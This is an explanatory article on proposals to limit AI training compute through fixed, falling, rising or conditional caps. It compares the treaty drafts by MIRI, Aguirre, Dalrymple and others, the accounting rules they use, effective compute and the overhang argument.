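# Proposals to Limit AI Training Compute by Schedule, Ratchet or Conditional Pause

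## What compute limits are and why some are designed to move

A compute limit caps how much computation a developer may use to train an AI system. From 2023 on, advocacy groups and independent researchers drafted treaties and rules built around such limits. Most feared that developers would build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knew how to control it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in February 2023 that the leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit the growth of the compute used for new models. A month later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, asked for a six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The drafted treaties and rules went further than either statement, since they generally set a numerical limit and many also specified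 how it should change.

### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a one followed by 24 zeros.

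FLOP per second, a similar-looking unit, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the compute used in training to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 53,000 such chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. In practice it would need more, because no real run keeps its chips at full speed throughout. The paper estimates that renting newer chips for a run of that size would cost roughly $7 million, and ten times as much for 10^26 FLOP, counting only the final large run and assuming a low rental price.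 Developers had been increasing the compute in their training runs about fourfold every year since 2010.

### Why regulators reached for compute

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to make a model, and in principle a government could try to restrict any of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compared the four in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and found compute by far the easiest to govern.

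Large-scale training is hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are also physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because they can be copied easily once published; the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips can also be counted and have specified speeds, whereas nobody has a good measure of talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how a state may control people. Finally, very few companies make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

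The same researchers cautioned that some data centres might be underground or inside other industrial sites, and that an inspector who finds a data centre still does not know what its owner is training there unless the owner reports it.

Limiting compute makes sense only if compute is related to what a model can do. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are patterns measured in past training runs. As compute rises, together with data and the number of parameters, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve. Abilities improve less smoothly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability,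 and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so in their judgment compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. They still favour it as a first filter, largely because a developer can calculate a run's compute before starting it, whereas tests of capability require a model that already exists, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent a dangerous system from being created.

### Thresholds that trigger duties and caps that forbid

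A threshold is a compute figure at which some duty begins. The best-known one in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of July 2026, still lists this figure. A developer may legally cross the threshold but must then, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If the developer argues that the model is less capable than its compute suggests and the Commission agrees, these duties no longer apply.

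The United States had a higher threshold for a while. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government for any model above 10^26 operations. It set a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also required owners to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, which is a measure of speed rather than of the total compute used in training. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). California's Senate Bill 1047 would at first have covered models above 10^26 FLOP, but the governor vetoed it.

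A compute cap is a limit above which training runs are forbidden, perhaps with an exemption for a licensed or international laboratory. The arithmetic is the same as for a reporting threshold, but a mistake in the number does much more harm. A reporting threshold set too low makes some companies fill in forms about harmless models, whereas a cap set too low stops those models from being built, and one set too high allows the training it was meant to prevent. Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, apart from a few precautions that a regulator can later lift, and that stricter rules should have higher thresholds. Treaty drafters have mostly done the opposite. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found that they generally start from lower figures than the laws do.

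The disagreement is partly about who should bear the burden when no one knows whether a model is safe. Heim and Koessler grant that setting the figure low gives a large margin of safety, but they consider the burden on developers whose models turn out to be harmless a real objection. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted one of the treaties in question, want developers to produce affirmative evidence of safety first. On that view, it is acceptable to delay a harmless model.

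Both sides agree that no figure can stay fixed for long. The main problem with a reporting threshold is that too many models come to exceed it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so a threshold meant to identify a few exceptional systems would cover many. That is an argument for raising it. With a cap, the concern is how capable a model developers can build while complying with it.

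### Effective compute

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of less compute, through better model designs, better training methods and better data. This is algorithmic progress, and a simple formula shows what it does to a cap:

E = C × A

Here C is training compute in FLOP. A is algorithmic efficiency: how much further one FLOP goes than it did in some chosen base year, for which A is set to 1. The product E is effective compute, the amount a developer would have needed in the base year, with the methods of that year, to train an equally good model. Because E is a product, growth factors multiply:

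growth factor of E = growth factor of C × growth factor of A

Suppose for simplicity that A doubles every year and that, without a limit, C would keep quadrupling every year. The table shows four policies over five years.

| Policy | C per year | E per year | C after 5 years | E after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | × 4 | × 8 | × 1,024 | × 32,768 |
| Cap that rises by half each year | × 1.5 | × 3 | × 7.6 | × 243 |
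| Fixed cap | × 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 32 |
| Cap that halves each year | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1/32 | × 1 |

After five years, a law that forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP and is never amended would permit a model as good as one that took 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. The effective limit would have risen 32-fold, or about a hundredfold at the nine-month doubling time that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites for language models. To hold E constant, C has to fall by the same factor that A rises. In the 32-fold case, the cap would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by the fifth year.

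Cheaper hardware does not affect A, because a better chip lowers the price of a FLOP without changing what a FLOP can achieve. Heim and Koessler object on these grounds to the wording of the AI Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for changing the threshold. Cheaper hardware does matter for enforcement, because more people can afford a run near the limit as prices fall.

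An inspector can count C but has to estimate A, and the estimate depends on which performance test is used. Estimating A also requires a finished model and may require access to a company's trade secrets. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now. Post-training, the additional training of an existing model, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of a task, complicates measurement further. They report that such enhancements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute and usually cost little. If a rule leaves post-training out of C, its benefits show up in A. A cap meant to hold E steady therefore also requires someone with the authority to determine how fast A is growing.

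Heim and Koessler regard the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest that a compute limit could need to fall. Defences may improve, society may adapt, or regulators may learn that models of a certain size are safe, and any of these would justify lowering the limit more slowly or even raising it. The right pace depends largely on whether the drafters want to freeze capability or only slow its growth.

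### Three families of moving limit

Both the AI Act and the revoked US order left it to officials to revise the figure as technology changed. Heim and Koessler mention an alternative, a figure that moves by rule, such as one always set at a tenth of the training compute of the largest existing model. That could work for reporting, but it makes little sense for a ban, since no lawful model could be large enough to raise the limit. Proposals for caps therefore use other ways of moving the limit, and they fall into roughly three groups.

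A rising limit goes up in small steps on a schedule known in advance. E still grows, and faster than C, but more slowly than it would if developers were free to choose. This approach is attractive because it avoids ending a long restriction with an overhang, a store of unused chips and methods that developers could use to make a sudden leap. A falling limit comes down as algorithms improve and is meant to keep E roughly constant. A conditional pause either forbids larger training runs until certain conditions are met, such as developers showing that they can control the resulting systems, or takes effect only once some warning sign appears.

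Several drafts combine these, so the labels in the following list give the main tendency. Two entries do not fit the scheme.

- March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), essay in *TIME*. Falling limit.
- July 2023: David Dalrymple, writing as "davidad" on the Alignment Forum, *Compute Thresholds*. Rising limit.
- October 2023: Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Ban with one exempt laboratory.
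- From October 2023: Tolga Bilge, open letter for an AI treaty and draft *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (TAISC). Falling limit.
- November 2023: Andrea Miotti, founder of the advocacy group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil, treaty for a global compute cap. Falling limit.
- 2023–2024: PauseAI, a campaign group, *PauseAI Proposal*. Conditional pause.
- October 2024: Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, ControlAI, *A Narrow Path*. Falling limit.
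- March 2025: Anthony Aguirre, Future of Life Institute, *Keep the Future Human*. Fixed cap.
- March 2025: Scholefield and colleagues, Existential Risk Observatory, *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Conditional pause.
- November 2025: Aaron Scher and colleagues, MIRI, draft international agreement on superintelligence. Falling limit.

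## What is counted and where the first limit is set

The effect of a 10^25 FLOP cap depends on which computations count toward the total. Developers often start from an existing model, train it on text generated by another model, and do some of the arithmetic at low precision to save time. If a rule counts only the final training run, a developer can stay under almost any cap by splitting the work into several runs.

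### Counting a model's ancestry

In *Compute Thresholds*, Dalrymple proposed that before starting a run, the developer add up all the computation in the run's causal history since September 2021. This includes the training of the base model, if there is one, and of any model that may have generated some of the training data. The computation in those models' own histories counts too. Dalrymple wanted to ban runs whose total exceeded a limit that would rise slightly every day, but he proposed no figure for the limit.

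The developer then has to convert the operations into a common unit, because computers store numbers in formats of different lengths. FP16 uses 16 bits per number and FP8 uses 8, which makes its arithmetic faster but less precise. Dalrymple multiplies each operation by a coefficient, for example 0.7 for the 4-bit format NF4, 1.0 for FP8, 1.2 for FP16, 1.3 for FP32 and 1.33 for FP64, and calls the result "standard FLOP". The coefficients are meant to reflect roughly how much an operation adds to the model's learning, which is why FP64's is barely higher than FP32's. He described the values as negotiable and wanted evidence for them, for instance from training runs that differ only in number format.

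Dalrymple's proposal also has a safe harbour for runs that start only from random numbers and data that the developer can prove existed before September 2021. For these runs, the developer doesn't have to count any earlier compute. Dalrymple gave no reason for the date. It presumably helps that data from before then contain little text by capable AI, since ChatGPT appeared more than a year later.

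This example shows how the totals build up. A company wants to fine-tune Model Y in a run called Z. Model Y is itself a fine-tuned version of Model X, and another model, G, wrote the training examples for run Z. All the work took place after September 2021. The chain of models comes from a comment under Dalrymple's post, but Model G was added and the figures are invented.

| Computation | Operations | Format | Coefficient | Standard FLOP |
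|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Model X | 6 × 10^24 | FP16 | 1.2 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning X into Y | 5 × 10^23 | FP8 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Training Model G | 2 × 10^24 | FP16 | 1.2 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Writing examples with G | 1 × 10^23 | FP8 | 1.0 | 0.1 × 10^24 |
| Run Z | 5 × 10^22 | FP16 | 1.2 | 0.06 × 10^24 |
| Total | 8.65 × 10^24 | | | 10.26 × 10^24 |

A cap of 10^25 standard FLOP would prohibit run Z because the total exceeds it, even though run Z accounts for less than 1 per cent of that total. Without the coefficients, the total would have been below the cap. The rule prevents developers from avoiding the cap by splitting training into several runs, but anyone who starts from a model near the cap can hardly modify that model.

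A literal reading also causes trouble with ordinary web data, because almost any recent collection of web pages contains some text written by GPT-4. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) cites an estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that compute would count toward the total for even a tiny model trained on those pages. The model's developer would have to use data from before September 2021 or persuade an inspector that the GPT-4 text did not count.

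### Aguirre's accounting and his two caps

Aguirre's 2023 essay referred readers to Dalrymple's proposal for the details of counting. By 2025 he had expanded the essay into *Keep the Future Human* and set out his own accounting rules in its *Appendixes*. He counts every computation that could have changed a single output of an AI system, including doubtful cases. The count again runs back through earlier models, but it has no fixed cutoff date and stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. That may deal with some of the web data, though someone has to judge which changes are significant.

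Aguirre defines a neural network's Training Compute as all the computation that went into it, including data preparation and fine-tuning. Output Compute adds the computation used to produce a particular answer, across all the networks involved. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation used for the next output divided by the time it takes. For one model running steadily, this is about the speed of the cluster it runs on.

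A fine-tuned model therefore carries the compute of the original model as well as that of the fine-tuning. Similarly, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, carries the larger model's compute. If the small model takes 10^23 FLOP and the larger one took 10^26, the small model counts as slightly more than 10^26. Aguirre makes an exception for discarded attempts. If a developer trains several models and a person picks the best, only that one counts. This is generous, since developers learn from failed attempts too.

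He proposes capping the total compute behind any output at 10^27 FLOP and the rate of computation at 10^20 FLOP per second. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in FP16, so the second cap corresponds to about 100,000 of these chips at full speed. A cluster of that size would reach 10^27 FLOP in just under four months. Developers would have to start reporting at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

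Aguirre calls both caps "adjustable as appropriate". In his example of an international regime, an agency may lower the limit to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if it finds this safe, with "provable safety guarantees" as the suggested standard. He gives no schedule or formula for changing them, so the caps stay where they are until officials act.

His own figures changed considerably between versions. In 2023 he left the caps as unknowns, N and M, but suggested that 10^25 FLOP might mark the boundary between AI that competes with humans and AI that surpasses them. A later revision gave 10^26 FLOP and 10^16 FLOP per second as example caps. By 2025 he had raised the training cap tenfold, to 10^27 FLOP, and the speed cap ten-thousandfold, to 10^20 FLOP per second.

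The 2025 speed cap still restricts very large systems, but it no longer keeps AI near human speed. Aguirre had argued that people cannot meaningfully oversee a system that runs far faster than they think, and had estimated that a model like GPT-4 needs about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to keep up with human thought. The 2025 cap allows about 30,000 times as much.

### The starting figures compared

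The table below lists the main figures. MIRI's come from its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and most of the others come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues. The table also includes Robert Trager and others, who proposed in 2023 that an international body certify how well each country regulates civilian AI.

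| FLOP | Proposal or law | What the figure triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil | Regulation begins |
| 10^22 | MIRI | Advance approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | MIRI | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10^23 | Bilge (TAISC) | Only a joint international laboratory may go higher |
| 10^24 | Trager and others | Regulation begins |
| 10^24 | Miotti and Wasil | Only a multinational consortium may go higher |
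| 10^24 | MIRI | Ban on new training runs |
| 10^25 | PauseAI | Safety evaluations decide whether work may continue |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Notification, evaluation and incident reports |
| 10^25 | Aguirre | Reporting |
| 2.5 × 10^25 | Bilge (TAISC) | Ban, including for the joint laboratory |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting |
| 10^26 | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Coverage by the bill |
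| 10^27 | Aguirre | Ban |

The numbers are only roughly comparable because the drafters count differently. MIRI counts either the total number of operations or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. If equivalence follows the number of bits, as it does in MIRI's measure of chip performance, 10^24 operations in FP32 count as 2 × 10^24, while 10^24 operations in FP8 still count as 10^24. Switching from FP16 to a shorter format therefore does not lower a developer's count. MIRI applies its limits to individual training runs, and its definitions do not settle whether several rounds of fine-tuning on the same model add up. Under Dalrymple's rule, they clearly do.

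### Why MIRI chose 10^24

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI's Technical Governance Team explains that it would prefer to limit capabilities directly but chose compute because developers can calculate it in advance. The team wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even an automated AI researcher.

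Scaling laws are of limited help here because a model's prediction error would still have to be linked to dangerous abilities in the real world. Benchmarks could provide that link, but making them reflect real use is notoriously difficult. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, but both had been changing.

The team had no estimate to work from, so it had to decide in which direction to err. It thought the models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense but might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out their models substantially helping novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake.

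MIRI therefore set the limit below the best existing models. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier but not at it. A training run at MIRI's limit would cost around a million dollars.

Some of this margin would disappear before the agreement began. MIRI imagined that it would take effect in one to two years, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. By then, training with 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of writing. Both comparison models fall within that range, so by MIRI's figures the limit would start at about their level. The team thought more recent data suggested even faster progress.

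A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, which is a reason to set a higher limit. The team gave this reason little weight, but it did want to avoid catching hobbyists by accident. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has the capacity of 16 H100s. It would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

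Existing models above the limit would stay in use. There were between 50 and 100 of them by mid-2025, and a ban on using them would have been unenforceable because anyone could download many of them. Instead, the draft limits further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The parallel is imperfect because MIRI's limit would not require scrapping the models above it.

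The team admits it is gambling that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. It also notes that people with other worries might want a different limit. Someone concerned about job losses, for example, might set it so low that no new model would surpass existing ones.

Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. He chose it on nearly the opposite principle, setting it above what anyone had used to train a model. He concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. He relies on legal liability and licensing to prevent such disruption, with the cap as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. MIRI relies far more on its cap, so it has more reason to set it low.

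Later evidence counts against starting so high. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that this includes post-training. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more. Still, at least on a conventional count, a cap of 10^27 would not have affected most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, the year after Aguirre proposed it.

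### What training compute misses

Scholefield et al. and MIRI both cite computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She objects that scaling laws are not laws of nature, which makes compute an unreliable proxy for risk. MIRI cites her work when it lists the weaknesses of its own measure: better data or algorithms can make up for less compute, the effects of post-training and inference are uncertain, and the counting rules remain ambiguous.

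The objection about data and algorithms is hard to answer by measuring something other than compute. Scholefield and colleagues report that Heim and Koessler consider model design hard to quantify and know of no objective or standardised measure of data quality. PauseAI adds the number of parameters and any expected capability beyond GPT-4 to its threshold, but acknowledges that capabilities are hard to predict. MIRI responds by proposing to restrict research so that algorithms and data improve more slowly.

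A threshold may make the problem worse. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that large companies can escape extra scrutiny by using less compute, while start-ups, universities and most Chinese developers already have to economise on it. Many of the resulting improvements are freely available. A cap creates a stronger incentive to economise than a reporting duty does, because under a cap greater efficiency is the only legal way to build a better model.

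Post-training has become more important since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the acceleration, but a count of compute that covered only the first stage of training would clearly leave out a lot.

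Dalrymple, Aguirre and MIRI all count post-training compute as well, but this solves only part of the problem. Heim and Koessler report that a small amount of post-training compute can be worth several times the original training compute. If so, adding that small amount to the total hardly captures its effect. For example, if a model used 10^26 FLOP before MIRI's draft agreement took effect, the agreement would still allow another 10^23 FLOP. This would increase the total by only 0.1%, but some of the most useful improvements might fit within that allowance.

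Inference raises a different difficulty, because a model can give better answers by computing for longer, without further training. Aguirre's Output Compute counts this computation, and his second cap limits its speed. MIRI's drafters set no comparable cap on inference, partly because controlling it would require more invasive measures. Their plan relies on stopping training before anyone has a model that could do catastrophic harm when run. They concede that reasoning models may be an early sign of trouble for this plan and that the technical situation could deteriorate if governments wait. Each year of delay adds more capable models that people would be allowed to keep using.

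Aguirre (2025) argues in *How to not build AGI* that compute can be counted "with relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed". The count depends heavily on those rules, which differ between the existing drafts. MIRI counts large-scale searches for the best training settings if they update a model's parameters, whereas Aguirre ignores attempts that a person discards. MIRI's definition of a training run also seems to leave out the work of a model that only writes training examples. The distilled model described earlier might therefore count as 10^26 FLOP under Aguirre's rules and 10^23 under MIRI's, a thousandfold difference that is as large as the one between their two bans.

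Supporters reply that the alternatives are worse. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that training compute tracks performance better than the number of users, the money spent or a model's "demonstrated impact", and that testing every model would crush many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on harmless systems. This is a good defence of using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also recommend. The argument is weaker for a cap, which gives regulators no later chance to examine the model and correct a mistake.

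By late 2026 some people were looking for other quantities to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Loss would therefore miss much of the progress that critics say FLOP counts undervalue.

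*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log its GPU-hours, the time its chips spend working, by type of work instead of by model. In the paper's example, a company reduces the share it spends on improving capabilities from 66 to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers. This avoids having to trace which earlier models a model was built from, but requires deciding which research counts as improving capabilities.

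## Limits that rise on a published schedule

Of the ten proposals listed at the start, only Dalrymple's has a limit that rises with the date. He published it in July 2023 as a short list of rules, not a finished treaty. It sets two thresholds. Above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, developers may train a model only under inspectors' supervision. Above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, training is forbidden by default. Both thresholds rise slightly every day on a schedule published in advance.

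### Dalrymple's two thresholds

The inspectors work for a state or an international body and specialise in evaluating large training runs. They must have no conflict of interest, past or present, with the organisation they inspect. They test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points during training, using a fixed share of the run's compute. If they see evidence that the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, they can pause the run at any time, and the developer can appeal. To judge the precautions, they would need standards in areas such as cybersecurity and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified). Dalrymple noted that most of these standards did not exist yet.

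He thought models below the Frontier threshold could safely be evaluated only after training, as long as their outputs did not yet reach people or vulnerable computer systems. He added that he did not mean to play down the risk of people misusing these smaller models.

When someone discovers a more efficient way to train, a neutral international board of experts can vote to lower the thresholds. The procedure is meant to be very fast but still formal. An exception to the Horizon ban is much harder to get, because a supermajority of the board has to find the case for the developer's safety mechanisms convincing and every party to the rules has to agree. A single government can therefore block an exception but not a cut. These rules favour caution, but the limits still keep rising whenever the board does nothing.

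Dalrymple left licensing, registration of training plans, chip tracking and verification for later work. He also gave neither a starting limit nor a daily rate of increase. The missing rate may be the more serious gap, since it determines whether the rule restrains anyone.

### What a slight daily increase adds up to

A limit that rises by 0.01% a day, compounded daily, grows by less than 4% a year. At 0.1% a day it grows by about 44% a year, and at 0.3% a day it almost triples.

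Algorithmic progress then multiplies the result. The table uses MIRI's figure of a threefold efficiency gain each year, with a sixfold gain as a faster case. The last row assumes that developers would otherwise keep quadrupling their training compute every year.

| Limit on training compute | Growth of limit per year | Effective compute per year, if efficiency triples | Effective compute per year, if efficiency grows sixfold | Years until effective compute is 1,000 times higher |
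|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | × 1 | × 3 | × 6 | 6.3 or 3.9 |
| Rises 0.1% a day | × 1.44 | × 4.3 | × 8.6 | 4.7 or 3.2 |
| Rises 0.3% a day | × 2.98 | × 9.0 | × 17.9 | 3.2 or 2.4 |
| No limit | × 4 | × 12 | × 24 | 2.8 or 2.2 |

A limit that rises 0.3% a day would hardly slow anyone down. It would delay a thousandfold increase by four or five months if efficiency triples each year, and by less than three months if efficiency grows sixfold each year. A limit that rises 0.1% a day would delay it by about two years if efficiency triples each year and about one year if it grows sixfold.

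These figures leave out the expert board. If its members adjusted the limit to offset every algorithmic gain, effective compute would grow only as fast as the schedule, or 1.44-fold a year at 0.1% a day. But with algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, the limit in FLOP would then have to fall by about half annually (1.44 ÷ 3 = 0.48).

Dalrymple seems to have had rarer interventions in mind, since he wrote of responding to new discoveries. If a single discovery halved the compute needed for a given capability and the board halved the limit in response, the limit would return to its old level after about 23 months if it rose 0.1% a day, or after less than eight months at 0.3%. The board might never vote on smaller improvements, which may add up to just as much.

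Raising the Frontier threshold also means that a training run that needs inspectors one year may not need them the next, even though better methods will let a run of that size produce a more capable model. This keeps the number of inspections manageable, but it is safe only if people have learned by then how to handle such models.

### The overhang argument

Dalrymple justified the schedule as a way to avoid the shock of a sudden increase in capabilities when a pause ends. The argument is roughly that the world keeps making chips and finding better methods during a pause, but nobody may use them for larger training runs. When the pause ends, developers use them all at once. The resulting jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years, because nobody has time to notice problems and adapt. A limit that rises every day lets developers use the new chips and methods gradually.

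If the amount of training compute developers could afford quadrupled each year, the overhang after a two-year freeze would let them train with 16 times the permitted amount. Better algorithms would add less to the overhang, because developers could still use new methods in runs below the limit and so get much of the benefit during the freeze. Methods would accumulate unused mainly if they helped only at larger scale, or if the pause banned all training.

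The factor of 16 also assumes that companies keep buying chips they cannot use for larger runs. A ban would make giant training clusters less valuable, but companies also need chips to serve customers, and many of those chips can also train models. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year in 2026 and had reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Some of that demand would presumably survive a cap on training runs, so some overhang seems likely unless the rules also limit chips.

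The leap at the end is less certain. Developers can leap at once only if the chips are already in data centres. Otherwise they have to build the capacity first, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time this takes. A government worried about the leap could also prevent chips from accumulating. In the LessWrong discussion of a later plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one commenter proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the chip factories and the machines needed to equip new factories. He guessed that rebuilding the supply chain and training cutting-edge AI again would then take 10 to 20 years.

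People also disagree about whether a sudden leap in AI capabilities is worse than a gradual climb. In September 2023, in a debate on pausing held by the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a sudden leap more likely. She also thought it would hold back safety research because researchers could study only models at about the level of GPT-4. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a 2026 review of the AI Futures Project's plan, takes nearly the opposite view of speed. It expects the danger to depend on how much people know about aligning AI when rapid progress begins. A later start could therefore be safer, even if progress is then faster, because that knowledge grows with time. The delay would help much less if Belrose is right that researchers can learn little from weaker models.

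The last step of the argument is weaker than it seems, because the danger of a leap gives only limited support for a schedule. A limit that rises by 0.1% a day still falls behind the compute developers could otherwise use. After two years, they could train with almost 8 times the permitted amount, and after five years with about 165 times. Under a freeze, those multiples would be 16 and 1,024. The schedule does shrink the overhang, but only by letting developers use more compute in the meantime. The gap between what they could use and what they may use measures how much the rule restrains them, and it is also the size of the leap if the rule ends.

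The advantage of a schedule over a two-year pause is that it has no end date for which everyone can prepare, since the limit can keep rising daily indefinitely. That advantage lasts only as long as governments keep the rule, and they can repeal a schedule as easily as a pause.

### Why the idea found few followers

Aguirre allowed his caps to move in either direction but set no timetable, and the other drafters of 2023 to 2025 preferred limits that fall, stay fixed or depend on conditions. One likely reason is that a rising schedule sets in advance when developers may use more compute. If a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute could escape human control, a rule that permits that amount in 2031 is useful only if someone solves the problem by then. MIRI's drafters did not want anyone to reach that amount until people knew more, so even a slow rise towards it would conflict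 with their aim.

Algorithmic progress also makes a rising limit harder to justify. Effective compute grows several-fold a year even under a fixed cap, so a drafter who wants gradual progress can get it without raising the cap. A schedule also needs a defensible rate, and because nobody knew in 2023 how quickly safety research would advance, a rate chosen then would have been little more than a guess.

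### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, returned to the idea of controlled growth. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three others wrote it as both a year-by-year story and a policy recommendation. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. According to the group's announcement, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

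Plan A would slow AI without stopping it for good, partly on the expectation that any agreement will eventually break down. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate nearly all existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of top human experts and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

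This ceiling resembles Dalrymple's rising limit, but it applies to capability instead of compute, and the two governments raise it as fast as they think is safe. That makes it more responsive than a timetable but also easier to dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, criticizes the scenario for leaving nations to bargain over which training practices to ban, weighted by their "clout". The treaty mostly provides the information they bargain with. Dalrymple's much shorter outline specifies who votes and what they vote on.

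The plan's numerical cap applies to how fast the world builds machines. In the passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, the countries in the deal limit growth in their total production of robots and compute to "only" fourfold a year and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. In 2032, the United States may have 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s.

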